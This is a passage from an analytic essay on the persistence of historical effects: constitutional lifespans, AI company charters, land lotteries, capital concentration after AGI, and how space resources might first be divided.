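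Selective publication adds to the difficulty. Researchers can test for links between many old events and many modern outcomes, and journals are more likely to publish a link than a failure to find one. Even if every published effect were real, the published studies would give a misleading picture of how long effects usually last. If 1,000 historical events each had an effect with a 1% chance of ending every year, about 49 of the effects would remain after 300 years. An economist who studied only those 49 would overestimate how long such effects usually last, because the average across all 1,000 would be about 100 years.

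Historians also complain that such studies go straight from an old cause to a modern outcome and skip what happened in between. In Peru, that included independence, peasant rebellions and a guerrilla war. Dell describes some of this history. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and landowners seized much of their land. If the government had protected those peasants in 1821, the mita's effect might have been much smaller today. Some of what looks like a 200-year effect may therefore be the result of a later decision.

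Voigtländer and Voth have a partial answer for Germany, where they found traces of antisemitism between the two periods. During riots against Jewish emancipation in 1819, people attacked Jews in 6% of the towns that had plague pogroms and 1% of the others. Churches or other buildings displayed obscene carvings of Jews in 5% of the towns with pogroms and none of the others. The numbers of towns are small, but these differences make an unbroken local tradition more believable.

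### How fast the effects fade

The German data allow a rough estimate of how quickly a gap between two societies shrinks. The correlation between plague pogroms and attacks in the 1920s is 0.17. In the earlier model of societies that switch between two states, the correlation between past and present shrinks at the same rate as the gap. A fall from 1 to 0.17 over about 575 years implies a decay of 0.3% a year. At that rate, half the gap would remain after about 225 years, 5% after 1,000 years, and less than one part in ten trillion after 10,000 years.

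This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a few recorded attacks are a crude measure of a whole town's beliefs, and crude measures lower correlations. If crude measurement alone would have reduced a perfect correlation to 0.5, the decay rate would be about 0.2% a year. Selective publication biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

Peru's haciendas provide a second estimate of decay. Around 1845, the share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was about 21 percentage points lower inside the old mita area than outside it. In 1940, the share of the whole rural population living on them was 12 points lower. If the two measures are comparable, the gap shrank by about 0.6% a year, though the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have shrunk. In 1969 the Peruvian government ordered the break-up of every hacienda, which ended this part of the effect within a few years. This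 is a good example of what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, and a decay rate calculated before 1969 would not have predicted it.

If an effect fades by 0.2% to 0.6% a year, its total over time equals about 170 to 500 years at full strength. That is far longer than most politicians or charities plan for, and it is a reason not to assume that changes in values usually vanish within a generation. But these figures come from effects that lasted long enough for economists to notice them, and the East German example suggests that other differences fade within decades.

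These studies also compare places with one another, so they don't show how the values of a whole civilisation change. Voigtländer and Voth point out that attitudes to homosexuality, premarital sex and working women have changed radically since the 1960s. A country with a history of ploughing could remain less equal for women than its neighbours even as women's lives improved enormously in all of them. A persistence study also couldn't detect a reform that improved values everywhere at once, because the reform would leave no difference between places.

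None of this rules out an effect that lasts for a million years. But an effect that faded by 0.01% a year would still have 94% of its strength after six centuries, and no study of trust or prejudice is precise enough to distinguish it from one that never faded.

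## Constitutions and founding commitments: how long they last and what survives

Unlike the Spanish officials who drew the mita's boundary in the 1570s with no plans for Peru's roads today, people who write constitutions plan for later centuries. They write down what they want to preserve, assign courts to protect it, and make it hard for their successors to change. Constitutions are therefore a good place to look for evidence on whether deliberate effort can make values last.

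The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that basic rules mostly change during "constitutional moments". In ordinary politics, officials make decisions while most citizens attend to other things. In a constitutional moment, a movement proposes new basic rules, its opponents resist through existing institutions, and the movement wins such broad and lasting support that the opponents give way. One of Ackerman's examples is the New Deal. The Supreme Court struck down much of Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme, voters re-elected him by a landslide in 1936, and from 1937 the Court let similar laws stand, even though the Constitution had not been amended to allow them.

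If Ackerman is right, these moments are plastic periods, and a reformer should prepare for the next one. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) rejects this kind of explanation in the case of democracies. He argues that amendments come when the existing rules frustrate a wide enough range of political actors, and that the amendment procedure determines how wide is enough. His theory implies that a reformer should spend less time waiting for a moment and more time building the coalition the procedure requires.

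The winners can entrench new rules by requiring a supermajority to amend them, such as two-thirds of a parliament, or by declaring some clauses unamendable. They can also let courts strike down laws that conflict with the rules, or sign treaties that give other countries a reason to object. But judges don't command armies, and most treaties let a government withdraw, so all these devices depend on people willing to defend them.

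### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson denied that one generation has any right to bind the next. The US Constitution, drafted mainly by Madison, had then been in force for six months. Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. He used French mortality tables to estimate when one generation gives way to the next. Half the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so he concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years.

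Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that repeal would work as well as expiry only if majorities could always get their way, which no form of government allows. Factions take over assemblies, bribes corrupt them, and representation is unequal. These obstacles protect a law that lasts until someone repeals it, but if the law expires, they hinder the people who want to keep it.

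Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and owe something for them. He argued that America's war debt, for example, had mainly benefited people not yet born. If property laws lapsed every 19 years, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what came next. He also warned that a constitution with an expiry date might create new factions, lose the respect that comes with age, and leave the country without a government if nobody agreed on a replacement.

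Madison preferred to assume that people consent to old laws unless they object. He admitted that this assumption was dangerous too, and he hoped Americans would remember Jefferson's principle when tempted to burden their successors. Much of their disagreement was about what should happen to old laws when nobody acts.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every national constitution in every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom, and found 792. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. Half of constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19% reach 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by the same scholars, puts the median lifespan at 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure. But few of these constitutions ended in the orderly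 review he wanted, and many fell after wars, coups or changes of regime.

A constant risk that ended half of constitutions within 18 years would end about 3.8% of surviving constitutions each year. That is more than ten times the rate at which old differences in antisemitism between German towns seem to have faded. It would also give a constitution about one chance in 9,000 of reaching 237 years, the US Constitution's present age. So either some constitutions were much more durable than others from the start, or constitutions become more durable with age. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaks at around 10 and 35 years and starts to fall only near 50, although few constitutions last long enough to show what happens later.

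Some of a constitution's content can survive when the constitution is replaced. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. After a year in which a country only amended its constitution, the correlation with the earlier version was 0.98. If these changes compound, about 31 years of amendments alter a constitution as much as one replacement does.

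A regime can also outlast its constitution or end before it does. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as authoritarian throughout. In Chile, General Pinochet's government wrote the 1980 constitution to make its authoritarian practices permanent. The constitution survived the return to democracy, though with major amendments.

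According to Elkins and colleagues, most constitutions end because a leader wants to do something they forbid. In 1937, Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void. Mexico's one-term limit for presidents has held since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute largely to Mexicans' respect for their constitution. When a rule is clear and widely respected, potential defenders can recognize a violation and have some confidence that others will resist it too.

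A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also tend to last longer if courts can interpret them or, only in democracies, if the public helps ratify them. The study adjusts for wealth, ethnic diversity and democracy, but countries didn't get their amendment rules at random, so the link between those rules and longer life may not be causal.

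Even if easy amendment prolongs a constitution's life, it does so partly by letting leaders make the changes they want. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina had their constitutions amended so that they could run again. The constitutions survived without their earlier limits on re-election. Easy amendment is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants a particular rule to last.

The evidence about detail is weaker. In 2007 Elkins and colleagues expected long, detailed constitutions to end sooner because they would constrain leaders more, but found that they lasted slightly longer. By 2009, in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, they had made detail one of the three main features in their theory, along with flexibility and inclusion. They may be right, but the revised theory needs to be tested on data other than those that helped suggest it.

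### Whether strict rules prevent amendments

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions and found that the strictness of formal amendment rules had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. They argue that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes to whether amendment is desirable, is a better predictor. They measure this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution.

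Tsebelis thinks they missed the effect because strict and lenient rules work differently. A strict rule makes amendments rare whatever politicians want, while a lenient rule allows amendments but gives no one a reason to make them. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of *Changing the Rules*, he tests this on 103 democracies, using experts' ratings of how important each amendment was. The average democracy amended its constitution in about a quarter of its years, but made a fundamental change only about once every 23 years. Countries with stricter rules made fewer amendments on average. The clearest pattern for fundamental amendments was that countries with strict rules nearly all had very few, while countries with lenient rules ranged from none to many.

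The two sides disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. Across the 66 countries that both cover, the correlation between Tsebelis's measure of difficulty and Ginsburg and Melton's is only 0.09. Tsebelis's results are still more plausible for this question, because they separate trivial amendments from ones that would undo a founding commitment. Strict rules probably protect such commitments from formal amendment, but politicians who can't amend a constitution may reinterpret or replace it.

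### Three constitutions that are hard to amend

*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking in which the constitutions of the United States, Germany and Japan tie as some of the hardest to amend, though their histories have been very different.

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1789 | 1949 | 1947 |
| Usual route to an amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Two-thirds of both houses | Two-thirds of both houses and a referendum |
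| Amendments so far | 27 | More than 60 | None |
| Special protection | Each state's equal vote in the Senate | Human dignity, democracy, federalism | None stated |

Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, and California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, but every state still elects two senators. The rule is one of the most successful cases of entrenchment in history, though it wasn't an ideal the founders shared. Madison argued against equal votes, and the large states accepted them because the small ones wouldn't otherwise have joined.

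The founders gave similar protection to the slave trade, but with an expiry date. Until 1808 Congress could not ban the import of slaves, and nobody could amend the Constitution to allow a ban. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the earliest date allowed. The clauses that protected slavery itself had no expiry date, and Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war.

Much of the rest has changed through interpretation. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* quotes the legal scholar Richard Kay's view that most of what Americans call constitutional law developed outside the text. For example, too few states had ratified the Equal Rights Amendment by its 1982 deadline, but by then courts had used an older clause to give women many of the same protections. Such changes are easier to reverse than amendments. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended a right to abortion that it had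 recognised in 1973. Griffin (2023), in *Why Amendment "Difficulty" Matters*, argues that the New Deal's supporters later lost legitimacy because they had not amended the text.

The people who drafted Germany's constitution remembered how Hitler's government had used a two-thirds vote in 1933 to give itself the power to make laws without parliament. Their "eternity clause" forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and federalism. German politicians have rewritten much of the rest, but these principles have survived for 77 years. Germany has also had prosperity, democratic allies and a public that mostly supports the principles, so it is hard to tell how much the clause itself has helped to preserve them.

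An unamendable text without such support can fail completely. In *Made to Be Broken*, Leviton interviews the constitutional scholar Richard Albert about the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote in 1669 for an English colony. Locke meant them to last forever and preserve a feudal order. The colony has since become two American states, neither of them feudal.

American occupation officials wrote most of Japan's constitution. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions of this kind may be less stable because the foreign power that enforces them eventually leaves. Yet Japan has not amended its constitution in nearly eighty years. One article bars Japan from ever maintaining land, sea or air forces. Japan has had "Self-Defense Forces" since 1954, and they are now among the world's best-funded militaries. In 2014 the cabinet decided that this article allows them to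 help defend an ally under attack. The article has lost much of its original meaning but not all, since these forces have never fought a war.

### What survived of the founders' values

The US Constitution and many of the founders' institutions have survived, but it is harder to say whether their values have. Americans still believe in free speech, elections and limits on government power. But many of the founders owned slaves, and few thought women should vote. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill judges that the founders' liberal values have lasted in modified form. That seems fair, although most of the founders would have opposed some of the changes.

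The founders' effect also depends on what would have happened without them. Canada and Australia became liberal democracies without a revolution, and Britain did so without a codified constitution. If Americans would have ended up with similar values by 1900 anyway, the founders' influence on those values lasted little more than a century, however long the Constitution lasts.

The American founders' influence could last far longer if, as in MacAskill's scenario, the United States builds superintelligence first and AI then enforces liberal ideals, and if those ideals owe something to the founding. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these three conditions have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, which gives a 3% chance that all of them hold. If the result lasted a million years, that would add 30,000 years to the expected duration of the founders' influence, compared with the two centuries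 or so that historians can observe.

The founders couldn't have predicted any of this in detail, but they could reasonably have expected a strong country with liberal institutions to have some influence on whatever came later. A modern reformer can hope for the same. However, the values AI might enforce would be those Americans hold at that time, after two centuries of amendment and reinterpretation. If someone had enforced the values of 1789 as effectively, slavery might never have ended.

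### Company charters

Some AI companies have founding commitments, which could matter a great deal if one of them builds AGI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors in 2019 and restructured again in October 2025.

OpenAI kept the mission and the nonprofit's formal control but dropped the cap on returns, which had made it harder to raise money. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit and holds about $130 billion of its equity. OpenAI also promised that the company's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital and gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth about $135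 billion.

California's attorney general spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's original plan and then a revised one. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the office won concessions on how OpenAI uses its charitable assets and on giving priority to safety. As with constitutions, the founding commitment did better because somebody outside the organisation had the power to defend it.

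Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control means much in practice. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the second of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline under the California agreement. A board with nine shared members can still put the mission first, but we won't know whether it will until doing so is expensive.

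Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and stockholders elect the rest. The trustees may not directly own the company's stock, and they choose their own successors. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

Jefferson would probably have objected to the trust, since it could keep choosing directors long after the people who set it up had died. Like most constitutions, it stays in force until somebody changes it, so its future depends on who can amend it and what they want. Both companies are too young to provide much evidence about persistence. OpenAI changed its basic structure twice in its first ten years, which would be frequent even for a constitution.

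### Founding rules for the arrival of AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published two proposals for governing a period in which AI suddenly speeds up technological progress. One would plan a constitutional moment in advance. The United States would commit to pause frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts judged that the period had begun. Delegates from the United States and other countries that verifiably paused would hold a convention that month to draft treaties on new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and other urgent matters. They could extend the convention if they needed longer.

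A month is very short for a convention. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 took almost four months to write the US Constitution, and the states took another nine to ratify it. The delegates had instructions only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to any change, and they ignored both limits. A convention on AI could likewise produce something nobody had authorised. It would also do badly on inclusion, since Forethought expects the United States to have the final say and doesn't propose a public vote. But the delegates would have AI to help them, and Forethought thinks people would prepare for years if they knew the convention was coming.

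Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes powerful enough to rule the world, whether or not anyone planned this. It tentatively suggests that a coalition of democratic countries should run the project under an interim agreement and renegotiate that agreement after a set number of years. The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Its members started with an interim agreement in 1964 and replaced it in 1973. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the new agreement limited every member to 40%.

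Forethought also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, so that nobody can take over by creating billions of digital citizens, but acknowledges that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate. This would be hard to correct, as it is in the US Senate, where the states that benefit from equal votes can refuse to give them up. The population ratio between the largest and smallest states took more than two centuries to grow fivefold. Digital populations could grow that much in months, so the interim agreement should expire before the shares become indefensible.

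The evidence from constitutions gives some support to allowing for revision, since constitutions that people can change tend to last longer and are less likely to preserve their authors' mistakes. It gives less reason to rely on time limits on power. Vargas abolished Brazil's constitution rather than leave office at the end of his term. Mexico's presidents have obeyed their term limits, partly because other people would have resisted if they hadn't. An AGI project that controlled the world's armies might face no such resistance if it stayed in power after its term ended.

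Forethought's proposal also doesn't settle what would happen if the talks failed. If the old agreement continued, the countries with the most votes would have a reason to stall. If it lapsed, nobody would have legal authority over the most powerful technology in the world, which is a much worse version of the interregnum that Madison feared. One way to reduce both dangers would be to let the project continue with much narrower powers until its members agreed on new terms. That would work only if the members had made sure, before the project became too powerful to stop, that they could take its other powers away.

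## Early allocation of land, capital and space as a lasting influence

In 1832 Georgia held a lottery for land it was taking from the Cherokee. Nearly every eligible white man entered, and officials drew the winners at random. The lottery is therefore close to an experiment on whether an early gift of property makes a lasting difference.

*Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2012) traced entrants in Georgia's 1832 land lottery to the 1850 census and found that winners were still richer on average, by about as much as a typical man owned. But *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2013) found hardly any trace of the prize in the next generation. Winners had slightly more children but didn't send them to school more. Their sons grew up no richer and no more literate than the sons of losers, and the winners' grandchildren did no better at school.

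These studies compare white men with one another. The lottery also helped move land from one nation to another, and that effect has lasted. Federal soldiers expelled the Cherokee in 1838, and the Cherokee Nation's reservation today is in Oklahoma. Property can change hands quickly within a group even when the division of property between groups changes little.

Georgia's surveyors divided the frontier into lots before settlers arrived, and lots in some areas were more than twice as large as those across a survey line. The Coase theorem predicts that this shouldn't have mattered for long if bargaining costs little, because neighbours will buy, sell and lease land until it is in its most productive use, whoever received it first. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, found that farm sizes matched the original lots almost one for one for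 50 to 80 years. The lots stopped influencing farm sizes only after about 150 years, and in the late nineteenth century the poor fit between the lots and the most productive farm sizes was still lowering land values by an estimated 20%.

*Peopling the Land by Lottery?* (Weiman, 2009) reports that large slaveholders on Georgia's western frontier quickly bought the best cotton land, often before moving there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. The lot boundaries lasted longer than any equality the land lottery might have produced.

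### What keeps an allocation in place

Transaction costs explain part of the difference. In Palm Springs, California, the federal government had given alternating blocks of land to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Indian owner, so both had land of the same quality. But federal rules made it hard to sell, mortgage or lease the tribe's blocks, and hardly anyone built houses there. According to the summary in Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*, the number and value of homes on the tribe's blocks converged with those on the neighbouring blocks after the government relaxed those rules in 1959.

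Land use converged, but a tribe that leases a block to a developer still owns it and collects the rent. The Coase theorem is about efficiency, so the first owners may stay rich even if it holds perfectly.

Owners can also use their wealth to protect it. Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, points out that property rights assign political influence and social standing along with wealth, and Peru's hacienda owners seem to have used their influence to get roads. In colonial India, the British gave ownership to landlords in some districts and dealt with cultivators or villages in others. India abolished the landlords' role in the 1950s, but decades later Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer, in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005), found lower farm investment and yields in the former landlord districts, which they linked to the politics that landlordism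 had left behind. Vegard Iversen, Richard Palmer-Jones and Kunal Sen later corrected the study's classification of one large region, the Central Provinces, and found no evidence that landlord districts had fallen behind after high-yielding crops arrived in the 1960s.

A strong enough government can end an allocation quickly. After the Second World War, Japan's government, backed by American occupation forces, made landlords sell land, which it then resold cheaply to their tenants. This was possible because the landlords had lost their political power. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth within a few years. Japan then capped the size of holdings and restricted transfers, which helped keep most farms tiny for decades, even when larger ones would have been more productive.

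Inheritance is a weak safeguard for an allocation, since heirs divide estates and spend them. Competition also moves property, when a better farmer buys out a worse one or an army takes the land. An allocation should therefore last longest where owners can't easily trade, control the government, face no serious rivals, and either don't die or can bind their heirs. Few owners in history have met all of these conditions.

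### Capital when machines can do the work

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become more concentrated in each generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

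Their reason is that machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. This has limited how far saving alone can widen inequality. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, a shortage of workers no longer lowers the return on extra capital. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and poor countries lose their usual way of catching up, bringing in modern equipment for workers who lack it.

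Ownership is already very unequal. The US Gini coefficient, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shareholdings. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

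Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests everything while another spends a fifth of its return. Their fortunes grow at 20% and 16% a year. If they start equal, the saver is about 30 times as rich as the spender after a century, although the spender's fortune is also nearly three million times its original size.

The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the first allocation decides everything. If the saving family starts with a thousandth of the other family's wealth, it still overtakes the other after about 200 years. In this model, patience matters more than an early lead in the very long run, unless the rich can also keep earning higher returns. Trammell and Patel think they may, because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private and accept only large investors. They also expect a growing share of income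 to go to trusts and charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must spend about 5% of their assets a year, but one earning 20% would still grow quickly.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't move their capital to a tax haven. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. For workers' share of income to fall to zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new saving however much has already accumulated. Scarce land or energy could prevent the second condition from holding, as could rapid progress that makes old machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips already lose 30% of their value each year. Albrecht also argues that as long as workers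 still matter, taxing capital hurts them by leaving them with less equipment.

Albrecht is probably right that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100%. An early allocation could still last a long time if owners received 80% of income, but people without capital could buy some by saving from their wages, which would make up the other 20%.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay raises a different problem, that AIs may end up owning the capital. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and AIs would understand them better than competing humans would. In that case, the humans who are richest at the start would be like the lottery winners of 1832, whose luck did little for their grandchildren.

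### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson applies a similar argument to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. After AGI, however, an economy could turn its output into more robots and AI workers, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson represents this with the formula

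Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size.

Suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output, don't trade and can't copy each other. If k is 0.001, they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
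|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can only apply until growth reaches some physical limit. Even so, a moderate lead becomes overwhelming without any use of force.

Even the largest economy can be outgrown if other countries trade freely with one another. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and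 its allies together already have more than half.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can adopt inventions that the leader had to develop at great cost, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would want to sell their technology abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become much rarer once AIs do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

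A technological lead might not last, because others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took control of the rest while it was far ahead could keep its advantage even after others caught up technologically.

### Why a first division of the stars might last

Military technology is defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill suggests that the defender's advantage could be permanent between star systems. An attacker would have to send its forces across several light-years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender could draw on the whole output of a star. If no later invention changed this balance,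 whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely.

The division of space could also happen soon after AI causes an explosion in technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies they could reach. The probes could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build industry on arrival.

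Nobody has shown that space would be defence-dominant. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, notes that military planners see it as offence-dominant today. Salter (2026) reports in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that the United States admitted in September 2026 that it keeps weapons in orbit. Russia has blown up one of its own satellites, scattering more than 1,500 trackable fragments. Satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths, so their vulnerability is weak evidence about fortified star systems. But any division of the stars would begin in the solar system, where attackers are close.

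Distance doesn't protect against every weapon either. A one-kilogram object moving at 99% of the speed of light has the energy of a 130-megaton bomb, more than twice the largest ever tested. If someone launched it from ten light-years away, the defenders would see the launch only about 37 days before it hit. Such weapons might wreck a star system without capturing it, so defenders could still keep their territory from anyone who wanted to use it, but they would be less safe from someone who wanted only to destroy it or threaten to.

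### First possession, auctions and negotiated shares

If the first division of resources would last, the rule for making it matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group of countries has 90% of the world's launch capacity, 60% of its wealth and 15% of its people. If the stars belong to whoever reaches them first, that group might take 90% of them. An auction might give it about 60%, and equal shares per person would give it 15%.

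Giving resources to whoever claims them first favours the fastest, and competitors may waste much of what they are racing for. In the Oklahoma land rush of 1889, some settlers slipped in early to claim the best plots. By 1892 the land office had about 5,000 disputed claims, according to New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space*. The government usually cancelled the early claims, but many of these settlers had already exploited or sold the land. In space, racers might burn much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster, and the winners could be people who care about little except acquiring more.

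Auctioning galaxies would avoid a race to claim them, but it would favour whoever was rich at the time. It would also favour people with unlimited ambitions, because someone who wants to fill the universe with monuments to a god or a leader would bid everything they had for a distant galaxy, while someone who wants a long, comfortable life has little use for one. Sharing the proceeds equally would compensate those who lost out but give them no say over how the galaxies were used.

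Negotiation could give shares to people who have neither rockets nor money. But the outcome would depend on who took part in the talks, and MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure can rest on mistaken principles. Delegates might, for instance, give digital minds no share. Recipients might also sell too soon. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many people sold theirs for very little. A temporary ban on selling would help, but it would also prevent some useful trades.

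Trade could correct some mistakes in any of these divisions. But sellers keep what they receive in exchange, so MacAskill expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first one. Bargaining would also be extremely slow. Farmers in Georgia could reach a neighbour in an afternoon, and the original lots still took 150 years to stop mattering. If an owner in the Andromeda galaxy broke an agreement with someone on Earth, the person on Earth wouldn't find out for more than two million years.

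### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. It leaves space free for all countries to explore and use, makes governments responsible for their companies' activities there, and bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* traces the principle of open access to Sputnik, the first satellite, which passed over many countries in 1957 without any of them objecting.

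International law doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company mines in space. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the material they extract from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* compares this to John Locke's view that people acquire property through labour, and reports complaints that the United States had bypassed the UN's committee on space. If the American interpretation is correct, a company could take most of the useful metal in the asteroid belt without owning an asteroid.

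Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon without real property* (2026) treats the treaty as an obstacle to settlement and calls for full property rights. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes delaying large claims instead. He suggests rules that would take effect only if, say, the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests a clause in new treaties making any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Few governments expect to reach another star soon, so such a clause might meet little resistance now.

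The Outer Space Treaty contains no formula for sharing resources and creates no court to enforce its terms. Any member can leave with a year's notice. The treaty has shaped expectations for nearly sixty years, but for most of that time nobody could have made much money by breaking it.

### Shutting rivals out

A first mover might also try to stop others from reaching space at all. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) consider two ways to do this. In one, a "soft lock-out", the leader occupies the best orbits and lunar sites. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion (roughly 5–7%) to the cost of a rival's $1 trillion space industry, which wouldn't deter a serious competitor.

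In a "hard lock-out", the leader uses weapons in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they take off. Such a system would cost about $150–390 billion to build, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States can afford this and is already planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system with similar capabilities and an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, though using them to close space to other countries would violate the freedom of access the treaty guarantees.

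Rivals could launch too many rockets to intercept, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues give a 5% chance that a lock-out would let the first mover dominate everyone else. They give an 85% chance that growth in space would give the leader a large advantage that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and a 10% chance that power in space would simply reflect power on Earth. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it, even though SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

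These estimates make permanent exclusion look unlikely, but a temporary advantage might still have permanent effects. If the leader divided up the stars while it was ahead, and star systems were easier to defend than to attack, rivals that later matched its technology could have nothing left to claim.

### A guard on every probe

Secure borders would also protect owners who did terrible things behind them. A separate Forethought proposal would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would remain more powerful than the colony it accompanied. It would let colonists live as they liked, but stop them from stealing others' resources, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or trying to destroy the universe, which might be possible under some speculative physics.

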